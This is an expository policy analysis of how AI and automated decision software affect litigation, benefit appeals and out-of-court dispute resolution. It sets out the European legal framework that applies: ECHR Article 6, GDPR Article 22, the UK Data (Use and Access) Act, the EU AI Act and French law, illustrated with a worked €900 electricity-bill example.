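Automation inside an agency could also send more people to court. Researchers could test this in Brazil, where the social security institute (INSS) decides many benefit applications automatically and people can challenge its refusals in the federal courts. But the INSS was one of the country's most frequently sued bodies long before it automated these decisions, so a large number of lawsuits would be weak evidence that automation had increased litigation.

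Lawsuits can rise because software refuses more applications or because it decides them faster. Suppose officials refuse 40 of every 100 applications and a tenth of the people refused sue. That makes four lawsuits. If software refuses 50 and the same share sue, there are five. But software that only cleared a backlog faster would also cause a temporary rise in lawsuits, as faster decisions can with asylum appeals. A fair test would compare how often judges overturn automated and manual refusals of the same benefit.

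British benefit appeals illustrate the same difficulty. The Ministry of Justice counted 46,000 new appeals in April to June 2026, up 55 percent from a year earlier. Claimants won 60 percent of the cases decided at a hearing, the same share as a year earlier. This steady success rate is weak evidence that chatbots are not producing hopeless appeals, because cases took 37 weeks on average and most of those decided probably began before the steepest part of the rise. The figures also do not identify who used AI, or whether an automated decision prompted the appeal.

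### Explaining decisions to the people they affect

AI could also help people understand an agency's decision before they decide whether to challenge it. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (Caputo 2026) argues that governments need expertise to handle complicated problems, but that this expertise makes their decisions hard for courts, legislators and the public to understand. AI could explain technical material in plain language, identify the assumptions behind a decision and let people ask questions about a large record cheaply.

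An AI tool could have helped someone with a Robodebt notice spot the income averaging and identify which payslip would defeat the claim. A tool that explained why a refusal was correct might also save someone a pointless appeal.

Caputo proposes three legal changes to govern agencies' own AI. Agencies would keep a dossier on each system's purpose, testing and versions. An update that effectively changed the rule a system applies would require a new public process. Courts would give more deference to agencies that had audited their systems properly. Caputo thinks current technology could support this, but only with testing in each field, continued monitoring and legal safeguards. He considers it more speculative that AI could one day let courts verify whether an agency's decision was right, as well as whether it followed the correct procedure.

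Deference to audits can hurt individuals. If an audit finds that a system is right 95 percent of the time, a judge may trust it more, and a claimant whose case is among the 5 percent it gets wrong may find it harder to prove her case. Any explanation she gets from the agency's own software also comes from her opponent. It would help her most to get a second opinion by giving the same record to a tool of her choice or to an adviser.

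### Claims and refusals in bulk

Companies and agencies can use the same technology and spread its cost over thousands of cases. Suppose a debt buyer owns 100,000 old accounts, and suing would bring in an average of $80 per account. If preparing a claim costs $100, it won't sue. If AI cuts the cost to $20, suing on all of them becomes profitable. In American courts where most debtors never respond, the company would win many of these cases even if its records were poor. To contest a claim with AI, each debtor would have to learn about the claim, find a chatbot and use it correctly before the deadline.

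An insurer could also generate a detailed, individual refusal for every claimant. Agencies in Australia and Michigan have already used software without generative AI to accuse people faster than people could respond. A chatbot helps those who use one to keep up, but it doesn't help people who never open the letter that accuses them or refuses their claim.

Federal filings do not yet show a clear surge in cases where every party has a lawyer. Zhang and colleagues count about 36,000 more such cases in 2025 than in 2022, almost twice the increase in self-represented cases. But 2022 was a low year, and the 2025 total was still 3 percent below that of 2019. These data also exclude state courts, where most debt suits are filed.

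Lawyers and other professionals are also writing more. Shah and Levy found that filings, orders and other entries in the first six months of a case rose by 23 percent where the parties had lawyers and by 38 percent in self-represented cases. Regulation Tomorrow, a legal blog, reports that professional representatives using AI have sent the Financial Ombudsman Service about 200 pages in response to a provisional decision of six to eight pages. If both sides do this, a judge or caseworker has much more to read about the same dispute, and a person without AI may find it harder to follow her own case.

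### Do more claims lead to more diversion?

Congress controls the number of federal judges, so Shah and Levy suggest, as a government might, sending simple cases to magistrate judges, lower courts or special triage procedures. They also raise the possibility of a new lower court that would handle the simplest cases mostly with AI. Most of these cases would stay within the court system, but people with simple cases would probably get less of a judge's attention.

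British officials have so far responded mainly inside the employment tribunals. In March 2026, a justice minister told Parliament that the government had not formally assessed AI's effect on the caseload. *Employment Tribunals Service* (Levitt, 2026) lists the response as more judges, legal officers to manage cases, better software and remote hearings. In June, the tribunals' presidents told judges to take a stricter approach to interim relief (Dino, 2026, *UK employment tribunals tighten interim relief rules amid AI-driven surge in claims*). This is the clearest case of officials changing a procedure partly because of AI, and it did not move disputes out of the tribunals.

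The tribunals also encourage settlement. They have trained 40 more judges as mediators, and a regional judge reported that 72 percent of judicial mediations succeed, saving more than 3,000 hearing days. The long waits would justify encouraging settlement even without AI.

Acas is the closest example of rising demand pushing disputes toward a channel with fewer safeguards. It told the October 2025 meeting that it had changed its guidance to manage the growing number of requests, and now encourages workers to make full use of any appeal process first. Workers normally appeal to the employer, the other party to the dispute. But they do not have to follow this advice, and Acas did not attribute the growth to AI.

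In the United States, an important recent change moved cases in the opposite direction, from agencies to courts with juries. Caputo describes how the Supreme Court's 2024 decision in *SEC v. Jarkesy* did this for some civil-penalty cases. The Court acted on constitutional grounds, regardless of the effect on the courts' workload.

There is therefore no good evidence yet that a government has taken disputes away from judges because people were using AI to bring them. The British asylum plan fits that explanation poorly. The government proposes to replace judges only for immigration and asylum appeals, but new appeals of that kind fell by 21 percent in April to June 2026, while benefit appeals and single employment claims rose sharply. The government's argument depends on the backlog of 156,000 cases, and a backlog can keep growing after new claims start to fall. Open benefit appeals have risen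 by 63 percent in a year, to 129,000, and a minister could make the same argument for moving them too, without showing that AI had written any of them.

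## European rules on automated decisions outside court

A European government or company that moves disputes out of court must follow several sets of rules, most of them written for other purposes. Human rights law determines when people must be able to reach an independent tribunal. Data protection law limits decisions that software makes alone, and the European Union's AI Act regulates some of the software.

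### When an agency may decide first

Article 6 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which binds 46 countries including the United Kingdom, gives people a right to a fair hearing before an independent and impartial tribunal when their civil rights are in dispute. This covers disputes over debts and most welfare benefits.

An agency can still make the first decision. In *De Cubber v. Belgium*, the European Court of Human Rights repeated the basic rule that either the deciding body must meet the requirements of Article 6 itself, or people must be able to challenge its decision before "a judicial body that has full jurisdiction". In principle, that means a court that can decide questions of fact as well as law.

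In practice, the court often accepts less. *‘Full Jurisdiction’ Under Article 6 ECHR*, an article in European Public Law, describes the court's case law as inconsistent and finds that it tends to tolerate weaker review in civil cases. In *Bryan v. United Kingdom* (1995), for example, the court accepted that an appeal on points of law was sufficient review of a planning inspector's decision, although the High Court could not rehear the facts.

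In *Tsfayo v. United Kingdom* (2006), by contrast, the European Court of Human Rights found a violation. A woman had asked her local council for backdated benefits, and a review board of councillors did not believe her reason for claiming late. The High Court refused her permission to seek judicial review. The European Court objected that the councillors belonged to the council that would have had to pay her, and that no court could reconsider whether she was telling the truth. A European agency with an appeal system like Nevada's, where the agency appoints the referees and judges rarely reopen the facts, might face the same objection.

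Asylum seekers cannot use this argument because the court held in *Maaouia v. France* (2000) that decisions about whether a foreigner may stay in a country do not concern civil rights. The British plan to replace asylum judges therefore has to satisfy only the convention's more flexible right to an effective remedy, even though the Home Office would have power over the new authority.

Because of Article 6, a state also cannot remove a whole range of civil claims from its courts without scrutiny under the convention, according to legalblog.ie's *Civil Fair Procedures [ECHR]*, a summary of the case law.

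People can give up their right to a court by agreeing to arbitration, but they must do so freely. In *Mutu and Pechstein v. Switzerland* (2018), a speed skater had to accept an arbitration clause or stop competing professionally. The European Court of Human Rights treated the arbitration as compulsory and required it to meet the standards of Article 6. Dutch customers, who could hardly avoid e-Court's clause, could have argued that their arbitration was also compulsory, though their right to choose a state court would have weakened the argument.

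### What Article 22 forbids

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, restricts some automated decisions, whether or not they involve a dispute. It applies to a decision about a person that is "based solely on automated processing" and has legal effects or affects the person in a similarly significant way. It covers simple formulas as well as AI, but it protects only individuals, so a construction company that lost an automated arbitration could not rely on it.

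A decision can fall under Article 22 even if a person signs it. Guidelines that European data protection authorities endorsed in 2018 say that, to avoid this, someone with the authority and competence to change the result must be meaningfully involved. An arbitrator who signed awards without looking at them, as one at e-Court reportedly did, would not meet that standard. Someone who read the file and agreed with the software probably would, even if they missed its mistakes, as may happen in Nevada.

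There are three exceptions:

- The decision is necessary for a contract between the person and the organization that controls the data.
- EU or national law authorizes it and includes suitable safeguards.
- The person has given explicit consent.

A creditor would have trouble using the contract exception for a disputed debt, because a human could decide the dispute instead. The creditor could ask for explicit consent, but a sentence deep in the standard terms is unlikely to be explicit enough. Even when either exception applies, the debtor can obtain human intervention, express her point of view and contest the decision.

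According to the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), Article 22 is a prohibition that applies even if nobody invokes it. In a European version of Robodebt, if software had issued the debts without a law that authorized this and provided safeguards, the agency would have broken the rule even for people who never opened their letters. But if an exception applies, people generally have to ask for human intervention, which few Robodebt recipients would have done.

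### Scores that others rely on

Companies might try to avoid Article 22 by having one firm produce a score and another make the decision. The CJEU's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA ruling, made this harder. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, gave a woman a poor score, and a lender refused her a loan. SCHUFA outlined how it calculated scores but called the details a trade secret and said its customers made the decisions.

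The court held that the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. If the court had ruled otherwise, perhaps neither company would have had to explain the result, because SCHUFA would not have been making a decision and the lender would not have known how SCHUFA calculated the score. The ruling depended on the German court's finding that banks almost always refused a loan when the score was low (commentary on Verfassungsblog, 2023).

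The same reasoning could apply to dispute resolution. Suppose a software company rates the strength of a debtor's defense, and an arbitration provider rules against nearly everyone with a low rating. The rating itself could well count as an automated decision, even though an arbitrator signs each award. The debtor would have to show how often arbitrators departed from the ratings. Awards are usually confidential, so she would probably need a regulator or a court to obtain those figures.

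A 2025 ruling clarified what an explanation must contain. An Austrian phone company had refused a customer a contract worth €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. The CJEU's *Automated credit assessment* (2025), a press release on the judgment, says that the person must be able to understand which of her data the assessment used and how. Handing over an algorithm is not enough, but telling her how different data would have changed the result may help. A company that claims the information is a trade secret must give it to the regulator or a court, which decides how much she may see.

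This kind of explanation would help someone disputing a bill. If a platform told the electricity customer that she would owe nothing had she moved out before April, she would know to send her new lease. Being told that the software had "considered the available evidence" would not help her.

### The United Kingdom's looser rule

The United Kingdom kept the GDPR after leaving the EU, but its Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22. The EU forbids significant decisions made solely by software unless an exception applies, while the British act generally allows them if the organization has an ordinary legal basis for using the data and offers safeguards. The act keeps a stricter rule for decisions that use sensitive data, such as information about health or ethnicity.

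A British company could therefore let software decide a disputed bill without the customer's explicit consent, if no other law or contract term prevented it. The company would have to tell her about the decision and let her respond, contest it and obtain human intervention. The EU attaches much the same rights to its exceptions. Customers who do nothing lose the most, because a general prohibition no longer protects them.

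The act defines a solely automated decision as one without meaningful human involvement, which is close to the European approach, but ministers can specify by regulation what counts as meaningful. A broad definition could exempt decisions with very little human input from the safeguards.

### When the AI Act applies

The AI Act requires providers of AI systems that it classifies as high-risk to manage risks, keep technical records, test accuracy and design the systems so that people can oversee them. This category includes AI meant to help a judicial authority research and interpret facts and law or apply the law to the facts of a case. It also includes AI used in similar ways in alternative dispute resolution (ADR), if the outcome has legal effects for the parties.

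The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) normally place arbitration in the high-risk category because awards are binding. They also include procedures whose outcome binds the business but not the consumer. Human review does not change the classification, because it depends on what the provider intends the system to do. An equivalent of the American Arbitration Association's AI Arbitrator would therefore be high-risk in Europe even if a human arbitrator rewrote every draft.

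The act exempts some systems that would otherwise qualify. The law firm Cuatrecasas lists four grounds: a narrow procedural task, an improvement to work that a person has already completed, the detection of patterns in past decisions without replacing human judgment, and preparation for an assessment. The Commission reads them narrowly, and a system that profiles people cannot use them. Its examples for courts, which also guide ADR, include these:

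| What the AI does | Draft classification |
|---|---|
| Drafts rulings in small claims | High-risk |
| Selects precedents and suggests how they apply to the facts | High-risk |
| Sorts new claims by type, such as contract or inheritance | Exempt as procedural or preparatory work |
| Sorts claims and recommends whether the court should admit them | High-risk |
| Lists facts that a judge's finished draft does not address | Exempt as a check on completed work |
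| Transcribes a hearing | Outside the category |
| Builds a chronology from the evidence without evaluating it | Outside the category |

The treatment of chronologies is questionable because software that merges an asylum seeker's two arrests into one effectively settles a disputed fact, even if its provider meant only to organize the file. However, the Commission says that combined systems count as one if their joint output influences a decision, so a provider cannot avoid the rules by splitting a drafting tool into parts that look harmless.

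Agencies are generally not judicial authorities under the draft. Other parts of the act cover AI that helps decide eligibility for essential public benefits or examine asylum applications, so a European version of Nevada's tool could still be high-risk. But the act's definition of AI is not meant to cover software that only carries out rules written by people, so it would probably exclude Robodebt, Michigan's fraud system and e-Court. *ODR and Online courts* (Krištofík and Loutocký, 2024) criticized an earlier definition as so broad that even a calculator could technically qualify. The narrower version avoids that problem but leaves out the kind of software that has done the most documented harm in these cases.

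The guidelines could still change. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) state that they are not binding and that only the CJEU can interpret the act with final authority.

The duties also do not apply yet. An amendment known as the Digital Omnibus postponed them for this category from August 2, 2026 to December 2, 2027, according to the law firm Arthur Cox. Kluwer Arbitration Blog's *We Still Need to Talk About the EU AI Act* (2026) attributes the delay partly to the Commission, which published its draft guidelines in May 2026, more than three months late. Systems already on the market when the duties begin are generally exempt until their design changes significantly, which gives private platforms a reason to launch early. Systems meant for public authorities, however, must eventually comply.

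### Tools that only suggest a settlement

The Commission's draft leaves out AI used in procedures that end in a voluntary agreement or a nonbinding recommendation. This makes sense if people can easily refuse, but less so if they believe the software knows what a judge would award. An accepted settlement is normally a binding contract, and EU law lets the parties to a mediation ask a court or another authority to make their agreement enforceable like a judgment. Under the draft, whether a procedure has legal effects is decided case by case under national law.

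A provider can therefore avoid the high-risk duties by selling software that recommends €450 instead of ordering it. The voluntary standards proposed in England have a similar gap. Article 22 may not protect the customer either, because she makes the final choice. She would have a better argument if the company's software rejected every other offer and automatically sued anyone who refused the suggested figure, since that figure would then largely determine what happened to her.

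The high-risk category for justice also leaves out tools that the parties and their lawyers use. A debt buyer could generate 100,000 claims with AI without having to follow the high-risk rules, but a court that used AI to draft rulings on those claims would have to comply.

France has partly closed the gap for settlement tools. A 2019 justice reform, Law 2019-222, forbids online conciliation, mediation and arbitration services from relying solely on algorithmic or automated processing of personal data. A service that uses any such processing must tell the parties explicitly and get their express consent. Any party can ask for the rules behind the processing and a clear explanation of how the service applied them in their case.

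The French law covers conventional software as well as AI, and suggestions as well as binding awards. Its weakness is the word "solely", because a mediator who forwards the software's figure with a polite message might satisfy the rule unless courts require a real contribution from the mediator. The law may also not cover a company's own negotiation chatbot, which is neither a mediator nor an arbitrator.

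### A €900 bill on an AI platform

Suppose the electricity company operates in an EU country. It sends its former customer a link to a private platform for settling the €900 bill for the months after she moved out. The platform's AI reads the company's records and her short reply, then suggests she pay €450. She accepts because she fears a lawsuit.

She has few specific protections, although the AI Act requires the provider to make sure people know when they are dealing with a chatbot. The result would be different if the software imposed the €450 itself, or if an arbitrator signed an award that it had drafted:

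| Rule | When it applies | AI suggests €450 | AI decides alone | Arbitrator signs AI draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR Article 22 | Now | Probably not | Yes | Only if the arbitrator's role is a formality |
| French law, if the service operates in France | Now | Notice, consent and a human role | Forbidden | Notice and consent |
| AI Act's high-risk duties | From December 2, 2027 | No | Yes | Yes |
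| Human review under EU consumer ADR law | From September 20, 2028 | No, because the company started the case | No, for the same reason | No, for the same reason |

The right in the last row comes from the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2025/2647 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025). The directive requires approved consumer dispute bodies to say in advance if they use automated means to reach decisions, and to let either party request a review by a qualified person. It covers software of every kind and includes procedures that only propose a solution. But it amends a 2013 directive that excludes "procedures initiated by a trader against a consumer" (European Union, 2013). The customer would have the right to a review if she had complained about the bill first and taken her complaint to an approved body, but she does not have it because the company pursued her. The rule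 therefore does not cover debt collection, where people most often fail to respond.

She has a better defense if the company relies on a contract clause that sends disputes to the platform. Under the European Union's *Unfair Contract Terms Directive (UCTD)*, an unfair term does not bind a consumer, and a term that forces her to give up going to court may well be unfair. For complaints that consumers bring, *Directive 2013/11/EU of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2013) provides more directly that an agreement made before the dispute does not bind her if it takes away her right to sue.

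These rules can keep the company from forcing her onto the platform, but they do little to protect her once she has voluntarily agreed to pay €450. The company can get half the money through the version with the fewest duties, and she has paid €450 she did not owe. A rule requiring the platform to ask whether she had lived at the address for the whole period, and to show her how her answer affected the figure, would protect her better than another consent box.

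### Whether the rules price out cheap services

Such duties may make inexpensive services unprofitable. If compliance costs a platform €300,000 a year and it handles 1,000 disputes in that time, the duties add €300 to the cost of each, which would end its use for most small debts. The added cost falls to €3 if the platform handles 100,000 disputes. Heavy fixed duties therefore favor large providers, including those that already depend on large creditors for their cases.

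*Migliorini and Ilhão Moreira on the EU AI Act and Arbitration* (2025) warns that the AI Act's demanding obligations fall on individual arbitrators as well as institutions and technology companies, and threaten the flexibility and confidentiality of arbitration. It proposes a targeted exemption. This is reasonable when two companies with lawyers choose an AI procedure together, but it would be hard to justify for a consumer who accepted the procedure by opening an account.

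Arbitration institutions have asked for a narrower change. The SCC Arbitration Institute's *Joint Letter Arbitration Institutions EU AI Act Consultation* (2026) argues that bodies that only administer cases, without power over the result, should fall outside the category, as court administrators do. This exemption seems fair for software that schedules hearings, but an institution that chooses and trains the tool that drafts its arbitrators' awards influences results and should not qualify. Kluwer Arbitration Blog's *AI in Arbitration* suggests that regulators treat such submissions as help in drafting a workable rule rather than as requests to avoid regulation.

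Krištofík and Loutocký object that constant human oversight defeats the purpose of automation, and prefer checks after the fact. Reviews on request would be cheap, mainly because most people never ask for one. If 5 percent of users did and each review cost €60, reviews would add €3 to the cost of the average dispute. For a similar cost, a platform could also review a random sample of unchallenged cases, which would find some of the errors affecting people who don't ask for a review.

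The EU's experience also suggests that the price of a decision is not always the main obstacle. The EU ran a website, since shut down, that referred consumers' complaints about online purchases to dispute bodies. *Can Artificial Intelligence and Modern Technologies Address the Common Issues* (Riepin, 2024) reports that 81 percent of cases closed automatically after 30 days and only 2 percent reached a dispute body, though 20 percent of the consumers surveyed said they had resolved their dispute on or off the platform. A case closed if the trader did not propose a dispute body or the two sides could not agree on one. Riepin doubts that AI would help much while traders can decline to take part and many outcomes are hard to enforce. A 2025 EU directive generally gives traders 20 working days to say whether they will take part, but they can still refuse unless another rule or a contract obliges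 them to take part.
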